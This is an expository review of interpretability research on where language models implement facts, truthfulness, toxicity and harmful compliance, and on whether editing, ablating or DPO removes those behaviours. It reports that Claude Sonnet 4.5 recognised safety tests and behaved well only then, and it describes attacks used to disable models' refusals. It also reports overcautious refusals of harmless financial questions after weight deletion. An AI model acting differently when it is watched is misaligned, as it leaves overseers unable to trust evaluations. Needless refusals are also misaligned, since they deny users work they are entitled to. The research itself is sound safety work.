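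| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact erasure is the most relevant task here, and tracing was almost useless for it. The erasure test used the 489 facts to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 0.02, since there is little to erase when the model has barely learned a fact.

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, a task that copies the tracing procedure almost exactly, with the same noise in the input and the same target answer. Fact forcing has little practical use, and Hase and colleagues included it to see whether they could recover any link between tracing and editing. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

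### Why an edit works where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information gradually, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They point out a difficulty with this hypothesis and leave the question open. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so later layers must depend on receiving the right information at the right depth.

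*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a more detailed mechanism. A network with three hidden units illustrates it. The first unit copies the input, but the output does not depend on it. The second is always zero, but if it were active, the output would include twice its value. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. An input of 1 therefore gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1.

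A researcher who wants the network to behave as if the input were 5 could simply overwrite the third unit. The researcher could also patch along the diagonal direction between the first two units, using the activation from a run with an input of 5. The first unit differs between the two runs, and because the patch changes both units together, that difference changes the second unit too. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output through two units that play no part in the network's normal computation, while the third unit still holds the original 1.

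MLP layers have many directions like the first unit. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it writes. Those activations still differ between "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum", because the layer receives the subject from earlier layers. A rank-one edit can use that difference to trigger a new output. For the edit to work, the layer only has to receive information about the subject, and doesn't need to store the fact.

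The paper found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a one-dimensional intervention of this kind closely approximates a ROME edit. When the researchers removed the part of the intervention that cannot affect the layer's output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. In a separate task with GPT-2 small, they replaced an MLP layer's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction that changed the model's behaviour. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, so a behaviour can be controlled from a layer that stores nothing about it.

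The researchers call the patching result an "illusion", but they admit that using the term requires knowing what would count as the true explanation, which is hard to define. Another possible explanation is that the layer contains two meaningful directions that normally cancel. They find this less plausible, partly because the effect appears even with random weights. They accept that fact editing can legitimately use a dormant pathway, since the aim is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

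### Truthfulness and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, a broader target than a single fact, in Alpaca-7B, an open chat model. They reproduced inference-time intervention, an earlier method whose results had seemed to show that a few attention heads control whether the model tells the truth. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

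The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, it subtracts the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones, and adds a multiple of this difference to the head's activation whenever the model writes a token. A judge model then rates the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main result is the product of the two ratings. The informativeness rating is necessary because a model that always declines to answer would never state a falsehood.

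As a control, Wang and Veitch repeated the intervention on 16 randomly chosen sets of 16 heads. The located heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many random sets had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that truthfulness has a location.

But the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The probe and the edit use statistics from the same activations, so a head where the probe does badly also gets a noisy, badly aimed edit. To judge a location fairly, Wang and Veitch argue, one should apply the best possible edit there. They searched for that edit with a form of preference training similar to DPO, which favours true answers over false ones. For layer *l* and a chosen set of heads *S*, the edited residual stream is:

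$$\mathbf{r}^{\,l+1} = \mathbf{r}^{\,l+1}_{\text{orig}} + \langle \mathbf{a}^l, \mathbf{o}^l \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W^l_h\, \mathbf{b}^l_h$$

For each head *h*, the edit adds a vector **b** to the head's output, and the matrix *W* maps that vector into the residual stream. The vector **o** holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and its product with the learned vector **a** sets the edit's strength for each token. Training adjusts **a** and **b**, with **b** fixed at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

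With optimised edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as the same training applied to every head in the model. The random sets from the first comparison were often just as good, so their earlier poor results came from the edit, not the heads.

Sixteen heads might give an optimiser enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also optimised edits at single heads, choosing 24 at random. At five of them, the edit did as well as training the whole model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

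Each single-head edit restricts **b**, so it writes to only one head, but **a** can still read all 32 heads in the layer. A successful edit may therefore use information about truthfulness from neighbouring heads. This doesn't restore the claim that the located heads are special, but it means the experiment shows more about how many heads can be used to change the model's behaviour than about how many contain the information the edit needs.

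### What a successful edit is evidence for

The more often edits succeed at the wrong place, the less a successful edit supports a proposed location. Suppose an edit at the head responsible for a behaviour always works, and an edit at any other head works 5 times in 24, the rate Wang and Veitch found. A success then multiplies the odds that the edited head is the right one by 24/5, or about 5. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise only to about 1 to 200. When 16 heads are edited at a time, random sets often do just as well, so a success changes the odds very little.

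Wang and Veitch conclude that edits of this kind cannot by themselves support a claim of localisation, which could mean several things. The weakest is that an edit at the location can change the behaviour, which a successful edit shows by definition. The strongest is that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require this. There may be useful meanings in between, but they see none that a location could satisfy if it were no better than a random one.

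The heads located by the probes still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed true and false answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows", even if not for what it writes, but they don't regard this as firm evidence. The study also covers only one model, one behaviour and one set of questions.

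### When the network compensates for a deletion

Both experiments edit the model by adding something to the residual stream. A researcher who has located a harmful component may prefer to delete it so that it can no longer contribute, but the rest of the network often compensates for the loss.

In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John gives someone a drink. Three attention heads help by copying "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that deleting all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

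McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle layers. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout cannot explain the redundancy.

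Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the effect is common when they ablated individual heads in several families of models processing ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial, varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the missing head. Some of it occurred because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing logits. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda cautiously estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

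They traced another part to neurons that partly cancel earlier components. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If someone deletes the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no backup has taken over the head's task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They varied the strength of a signal, rather than deleting it, in four models that were judging whether statements were true. The responses were close to linear, rather than showing the threshold expected if backups switched on only when the signal was lost. Of the 81 downstream directions the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those also opposed the signal in the intact model. Seven of the ten heads they could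 test in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit behaved the same way. This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups in that circuit as dormant until the main heads are gone.

The disagreement affects how well a researcher deleting components can predict the model's compensation. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the compensation is partly predictable, because the strength of a direction's response correlated at 0.73 with how closely its weights align with the signal. If dormant backups exist, examining the intact model may not reveal them. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the main one.

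On either account, self-repair is a reason not to rely on finding and deleting the main component. Ablation can make an important component look minor, and deleting that component can leave most of the behaviour in place. Training on outputs avoids this problem, at least on the training prompts, because the loss is computed from the network's output after any compensation. On other prompts, a backup component may still produce the behaviour.

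Self-repair is also a reason to locate the behaviour more thoroughly. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, re-tested every remaining head, and ranked them by how much their importance had grown. A known backup ranked above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. A researcher could use such a ranking to delete the backups as well.

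Large models may also compensate less than small ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated enough name-copying heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right answer in models of different sizes. A model with 410 million parameters recovered the whole loss and slightly more. In a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. The main reason was that the small model's cancelling heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so subtracting less could offset more of the loss. The study tested a single task, and McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. Still, results from GPT-2 small may exaggerate how well a large model withstands a deletion. None of these studies measured harmful behaviour.

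### Side effects, erasure and other ways of locating

Even if removing a behaviour doesn't require knowing where it is implemented, an edit won't work just anywhere. ROME did badly at GPT-J's last layer, and 19 of the 24 single heads in Alpaca-7B fell short of full training. The choice of layer explained most of the variation in how well Hase and colleagues could suppress a fact. A developer who edits one place still needs a good one, but on this evidence, trying edits is a better way to find it than tracing.

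The experiments also measured outputs, so they are evidence about suppression, not erasure. Despite its name, the fact erasure task only requires an edit to lower the probability of the old answer. An edit can therefore score well while the fact remains elsewhere in the model, much as the third unit of the small network kept its original value. Neither study tested whether retraining the edited models brought back the old behaviour.

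The type of edit matters here, as it did in the two-neuron example. The edits at random heads resemble the offset, whereas Armengol-Estapé and colleagues deleted neurons and found that location mattered a great deal. So the finding that an offset works in many places does not contradict the finding that few places work for a deletion.

Hase and colleagues did test side effects, and tracing predicted those no better. For side effects on facts about similar subjects, tracing added at most 2 points to the variance explained in any version of the task, and at most 0.9 in fact erasure. They also checked whether an edit damaged the model's general understanding of the subject, as when changing an island's location makes the model describe it as a university campus. Editing later layers generally did less of this damage, although earlier layers tended to do better on the other measures. The choice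 of layer can therefore affect the side effects, but the best layer depends on which side effect matters most.

Guo and colleagues, who defend localisation, accept much of this, but they blame methods that measure only a component's effect on the output. Hase and colleagues tested two such methods, tracing and one form of ablation, but did not test a search for the layers where the model first retrieves a fact.

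The choice of measure may also hide an advantage of editing by location. In Guo and colleagues' CounterFact experiment, editing the lookup layers beat editing random components on multiple-choice questions but not on prompts with the original wording. The rewrite score uses the original wording, so it could miss such a difference. Hase and colleagues' paraphrases are a harder test, but they still measure sentence completion.

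Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion in similar ways. They used short English prompts about simple facts, two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and a particular set of locating and editing methods. They still consider tracing useful for the separate question of where a model carries information, and credit it with helping to reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, where ROME works best. They also think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

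Later work on AI agents also gives a mixed answer. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on an overseer's corrections, either without restriction or only in a band of layers identified by causal tests, and the results differed between models. On Qwen, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million, left a similar error burden (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better) and did less damage to behaviour that was already fine. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the choice of layers and how much from training fewer weights.

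## The case for locating harm in order to understand it

A developer who only wants a model to stop producing abuse can try edits in many places and keep the one that works best. The developer may then not know why that edit worked or what else it changed. For this reason, some researchers want to find the parts of a model that produce harm even if nobody removes them.

A map of those parts could show which other abilities depend on them, and so which ones a later edit is likely to damage. Comparing maps made before and after a round of training can also show what the training changed. Outputs alone may not reveal this, as the two-neuron example showed.

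*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses localisation to explain the "alignment tax", the often-observed trade-off in which training a model to be safer can make it less helpful, and the reverse. The neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness. The researchers then copied the activations of the shared neurons between a model trained with DPO for safety and another trained for helpfulness. The safe model became more helpful and less safe in all three comparisons when it received the helpful model's activations. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. The researchers conclude that the two goals need different activation patterns from the same neurons. If they are right, deleting those neurons would not remove the trade-off, because both abilities depend on them.

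### Comparing a model with a toxic copy of itself

Fine-tuning makes it easier to study what training changes, because the researcher can compare the model before and after. *Executing Toxicity Mechanistic Localization of Toxic Behavior in a Fine-Tuned Transformer*, an informal 2026 write-up by a student who publishes as nullhawk, compares a GPT-2-style model with a copy fine-tuned on hate speech and offensive language. Its stated goal was to localise toxic behaviour, not remove it. The original model already produced swear words, and fine-tuning mainly made abuse aimed at particular groups more likely.

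The student used activation patching in both directions. Copying the original model's activations into the toxic copy's early layers had little effect, but copying them into its late layers, roughly 8 to 11, eliminated most of the toxicity. The late MLP layers mattered more than the late attention layers. Copying the toxic copy's activations into the original model's late layers made toxic words much more likely.

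This was the student's first project in the field, and the write-up warns that it is unfinished and may contain errors. Patching whole late layers is also a weak test of where a behaviour is implemented. By that depth the residual stream contains most of what the model has computed, so copying it would transfer almost any behaviour. The project illustrates the aim of locating a harmful behaviour without removing it, but its results are not reliable enough to use as evidence.

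### Deleting weights to see what depends on them

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim much more thoroughly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They wanted to know how a model's ability to comply with harmful requests is organised in its weights, and they deleted weights for the same reason that neurologists study patients with brain injuries. If damage to one place impairs one ability and spares another, the two abilities depend at least partly on different things. Their main experiments used three open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

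They began with 412 harmful requests, each paired with an answer from a version of the same model whose safeguards they had disabled. For each weight *W*ᵢⱼ they computed an importance score, which is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss and averaged over the examples:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

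The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*ᵢⱼ, so the loss should change by about −*I*. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score *I* of −0.1, and deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1. A higher loss means the harmful answer has become less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers. Weights with positive scores make those answers less likely, so the method doesn't remove them.

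Some of the weights that help to produce harmful answers are also needed for ordinary tasks. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues computed the score again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect on ordinary answers in either direction is risky to delete. They then set to zero only the weights in

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

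where *S*_harmful(*q*) is the fraction *q* of weights that contribute most to harmful answers, and *S*_ordinary(*p*) is the fraction *p* that matter most for ordinary ones. They chose *p* and *q* on a separate set of requests, looking for the setting that cut harmful answers while preserving the most accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

Gradient estimates can be wrong, so Orgad and colleagues used the score only to choose weights, and then tested what the model could do without those weights.

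### How few weights the behaviour depends on

Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters, sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. The researchers tested the models on new harmful requests, using a range of attacks on the models' safeguards. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that complied with the request and provided specific, relevant information.

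The reduction was far from complete under the strongest combination of attacks in the main tests, which left the models unable to refuse. Under these attacks, the deletion lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. Qwen-14B scored 0.13 after the deletion, but Qwen-32B still scored 0.46. When the models could no longer refuse, many of their answers became incoherent or repetitive.

Ordinary abilities declined much less. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to about 64% in Llama and from 69% to about 65% in Qwen-14B. Of these abilities, instruction-following declined most, partly because the models refused more often.

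As an unusually careful control, Orgad and colleagues also tried deleting random weights. They drew the same number from every weight matrix as they had deleted there originally, with nearly the same distribution of sizes. Deleting the located weights reduced harmful answers far more than deleting these random ones, which had essentially no effect.

However, the random deletions had almost no effect on ordinary abilities either. Most individual weights in a large model make little difference to anything, so outperforming random deletion shows that the score finds weights that matter, but not that they matter specifically for harm. In a second, more demanding control, the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and deleted a similar number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than deleting the top-ranked weights did: modestly less in Llama and much less in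 the two Qwen models. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more, so the ranking partly reflects how specific weights are to harm, as well as how much they matter overall.

The few weights involved are spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues tested this by deleting only the selected weights within a limited range of layers. In Llama, the range had to cover half the layers to match the effect of deleting all the selected weights. In the Qwen models, none of the ranges they tried, which covered up to half the layers, was enough. The ability to refuse, by contrast, depended on five to seven neighbouring layers. There is therefore probably no single layer where the model produces harmful answers, even though the behaviour depends on very few weights.

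### What different harms share

A model might produce malware and hate speech in different ways. To test this, the researchers chose weights using requests from one category of harm and measured the effect on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as asking for malware that steals personal data.

Deleting the weights chosen from one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, for almost every pair of categories. For example, deleting the weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but barely overlapped with the weights chosen for answering trivia questions.

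Shared weights make it more plausible that one intervention could cover several harms. If each harm had its own set of weights, a developer would have to find and edit every set, including those for harms that nobody had thought to test. Sharing also means that an edit meant for one category may change a model's behaviour in others.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether this separation is specific to harmful answers or whether their method would find it for any ability. They applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions, and could not separate it. As factual accuracy fell, the model's ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion.

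The contrast is informative, but the test was hard for factual knowledge to pass because a harmful answer scores highly only if it contains useful detail. A model that has lost many facts should therefore produce worse harmful answers too. A task that needs few facts would have made a fairer comparison. The result also concerns factual knowledge in general, whereas Armengol-Estapé and colleagues removed one narrow kind.

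### What preference training changed

Harmful answers were easier to separate in chat models than in most of the corresponding base models, which had not gone through safety training. Orgad and colleagues tracked this change in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. At each checkpoint they deleted different numbers of weights and recorded the largest drop in harmful answers for which trivia accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The last column comes from tests in which the model could not refuse, which the researchers ran only on the chat versions.

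| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Cut in harmful answers, refusal possible | Cut in harmful answers, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | – |
| After mid-training | 46% | – |
| After training on long texts | 70% | – |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 98% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Before preference training with DPO, much of the apparent separation came from refusals. Deleting the weights made the model more likely to refuse, but once it could no longer refuse, it still had most of its harmful ability. After DPO, the deletion also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first installs a refusal mechanism and later concentrates the production of harmful answers into fewer, more separable weights, which they call "mechanistic compression".

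This would be hard to learn from outputs, and it complicates the idea that safety training only adds an offset. The parts that produce harm can remain in the model while training changes how they are organised. The study doesn't establish that DPO caused the change, because each checkpoint had also received more training than the one before. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a controlled experiment. Mistral-7B-Instruct provides some evidence that safety training is the cause. Its developers trained it to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and with refusal disabled, the same procedure cut its harmful answers by only 12%, compared with 82% to 95% in the three main models.

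The Qwen base models fit the pattern less easily. They had not been through chat training, yet deletion cut their harmful answers by over 93%. The researchers point out that these models already used refusals or warnings in 40% to 48% of their answers, so their original training data probably included some safety examples. But OLMo 3 used them in 45% of its answers after mid-training, and its harmful answers were much harder to separate, so the amount of refusal cannot be the whole explanation. Size may also matter, because separation improved with size among the Qwen chat models, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none.

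### Producing harm and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether removing a model's ability to produce harm damages its ability to recognise it. After deleting the weights for harmful answers, they asked the models whether a request was harmful and, separately, why.

At first, the models also refused many of these questions, so the researchers had to bypass the refusals to measure the remaining ability. Llama's explanations then scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before the deletion, and Qwen-14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Both models still identified at least 90% of harmful requests. The sets of weights chosen separately for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm barely overlapped.

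These results support the researchers' view that a model can lose much of its ability to produce harm and still understand it. A content moderator needs this combination. But Llama also classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and a moderation system with that error rate would be unusable. Qwen-14B's rate rose from zero to 8%.

The models were also overcautious in ordinary use. Orgad and colleagues tested harmless questions about financial advice, because models learn to refuse some requests on that subject, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but Qwen-14B apologised in 73% of its answers and Qwen-32B in 46%. General benchmarks had largely missed this damage. In cases like this, knowing which other behaviours share parts with the harmful one can help a developer decide where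 to look for side effects.

Further training on harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to produce harmful answers, though some answers had the form of a harmful reply without any usable content. A separate judge model rated the answers less useful to a malicious user than those from models given the same training without the deletion. Still, most of the knowledge needed for harmful answers had survived. The deletion removed some weights but did not erase the behaviour, because the model could relearn it from what remained.

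Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. Deleting them impairs the model's ability to give such answers, but when the researchers kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working altogether. The full mechanism must therefore include parts that handle language in general. The researchers describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense", since a practical method would have to work on larger models and do less damage to answers to harmless requests. They also used the same approach to study emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

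### Whether understanding has to be useful

Critics of this kind of research often object that nobody can tell whether an account of how a model works is right until someone uses it. Researchers can produce a convincing account, with labelled neurons and diagrams, and never find out that it is wrong.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In an accompanying essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends judging research by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a model's activations into parts people can interpret. The team learned little about the tools' value from the usual measures of how accurately they reproduced the activations. It learned more by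 testing a prediction that classifiers built from the interpretable parts would perform better on unfamiliar data. That prediction mostly failed, and the team gave the tools lower priority.

The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes usefulness as a standard test for the whole field. It defines useful research as work that leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. It also calls for researchers to compare their methods with ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. The weight-deletion study, whose first author is also Hadas Orgad, meets part of this standard. It covers several models and measures side effects, but its controls were other sets of weights, not further safety training.

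The position paper still allows for exploratory work. One of its examples is the description of MLP layers as stores of keys and values, which was first published without any particular recommended action but later influenced methods for editing models. A strict test of usefulness at the time of publication would have undervalued it.

David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, goes further in defending research without an application. His essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares interpretability to the early telescope. Galileo impressed the Venetian senate by using one to spot distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI raises equally basic questions about what thinking is, and that researchers should pursue them even without a practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had been working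 on a serious scientific dispute, not just looking around, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. The example therefore supports research without an application better than research without a question. Galileo's claims were also easy to test, since anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the moons.

The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because it is enjoyable. They suggest exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then looking for a test that the findings could fail. They also hold work on very small models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because its results may be quirks that don't carry over to newer models. The same doubt applies to much of the research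 on toxic neurons.

Understanding how a safety method works can also have practical value even if the knowledge isn't used immediately. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works to someone who fixes software by changing settings until the problem disappears. The fix may stop working at any time, and the developer won't know which change will break it. The offset in the two-neuron example is such a fix, and someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted which prompts would make it fail.

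The essay also proposes ways to check an explanation without using it in practice. Researchers can replace a model's activations with those the explanation predicts, or switch off everything the explanation leaves out, and see whether the model still works. The essay's author admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. A critic replied in the comments that full understanding is probably unattainable, partly because self-repair makes it hard to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network.

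Understanding does need testing, as the objection says, but the test can be a prediction instead of a practical intervention. The DeepMind team itself counts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, provided that understanding the phenomenon matters for safety. Orgad and colleagues did something close to this in the financial-advice experiment, where they had reason to expect damage in a particular subject, looked for it and found it. An account that yields no such predictions is much harder to defend, however plausible its labels are.

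Practical success is also weaker evidence of understanding than the objection assumes. Edits at the wrong location often work, so a successful edit does little to confirm where a behaviour is implemented. The DeepMind team's main example of useful work is similar. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised safety tests and behaved well in them, so its measured rate of misbehaviour was 0%. When they subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team regards this as using a model's internals mainly to control it rather than to understand it.

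*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that tests of usefulness can mislead if they don't compare results with chance. Its title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which poor statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish. The random-location control provides the comparison with chance for claims about location, whether the researcher wants to remove a behaviour or only to understand it.

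Even a finding that beats chance may depend on how the researcher did the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that reasonable analysts could make differently, and found that evidence about circuits did not hold when those choices changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the single mechanism behind a behaviour. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that deleting a particular set of weights reduces harmful answers, which can be true even if deleting a different set would do the same.

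## What safety training does to the neurons behind toxic text

Several research groups have compared the neurons in language models before and after the models were trained, usually with DPO, to prefer polite text to abuse. The training hardly changed the weights, and the neurons that promote toxic words were still there.

### Training GPT-2 against toxicity

The finding comes from the 2024 study of GPT-2 medium by Lee and colleagues. They ranked the model's value vectors by how closely each one pointed in the direction of their toxicity probe, and kept the top 128. Several have a clear theme. One in layer 19 promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, they subtracted a multiple of the layer-19 vector from the last layer's residual stream. Average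 toxicity on 1,199 of the hardest prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained the original model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2's own most likely continuation served as the preferred one. For the other, they used the probe to steer the same model towards toxic text. DPO minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

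Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₊ the polite continuation and *y*₋ the toxic one. π is the probability the model being trained gives a continuation, and π_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it. β is a constant, and σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios of π to π_ref are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the polite continuation and halving that of the toxic one lowers the loss to 0.63.

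The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of continuations, so nobody has to specify which neurons are toxic. The probe helped produce the toxic examples, but DPO works the same way with examples from any source.

The model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 pairs. Its toxicity fell to 0.208, while its perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The trained model continued the opening "You are such a piece of" with "work" and then a compliment. Yet all its parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic vectors could therefore still promote toxic words if something activated their neurons. The conference version by Lee and colleagues also covers Llama-2-7B.

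### How small changes add up

After DPO, the toxic neurons' average activations fell although their key vectors had barely changed, so their input from the residual stream must have changed. Lee and colleagues compared the residual streams of the original and DPO-trained models on the same prompts, just before the MLP in layer 19. The stream had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the region that activates the toxic neuron in that layer.

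This shift builds up over the earlier layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toxic neuron activates when its match with the stream is above zero, and that a prompt gives a match of 1.

1. In GPT-2, a neuron that doesn't respond to a prompt usually has a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose an earlier neuron has an activation of −0.1.
2. DPO moves that neuron's value vector by 0.001 towards the toxic neuron's key.
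3. Because the activation is negative, the change reaches the stream with its sign reversed. The match falls by 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001.
4. If 10,000 earlier neurons change in this way, the match falls by 1 and the toxic neuron stays inactive.

The reversed sign explains why most value vectors in the layers leading up to layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the stream, a result that surprised Lee and colleagues.

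The small changes also have to reinforce one another. If 10,000 changes of this size had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.01. Training makes the changes reinforce one another because it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the same loss.

In the two-neuron example, a single number held the whole offset. DPO spreads its offset over many neurons, so each weight changes very little and the model keeps most of its other behaviour. But the toxic neurons remain intact, and Lee and colleagues restored the original level of toxicity with a small change to the weights.

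They suspect that the changes are small because DPO compares the model with its original copy, which discourages large departures from it. An earlier study of fine-tuning without this restraint found localised changes in late layers instead. The pattern may also be specific to DPO, since *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports that six preference-training algorithms changed models' internal representations in different ways.

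### How much the toxic neurons explain

On this account, toxicity falls because the toxic neurons fire less. If that is the whole explanation, turning down the same neurons in the original model should reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They trained each model with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. They scored the resulting text with Detoxify, a different toxicity classifier, so their scores are not comparable with those above.

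| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons turned down | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for less than half of the reduction in toxicity in every model, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Lee and colleagues developed their explanation on GPT-2 medium, the model it fits best.

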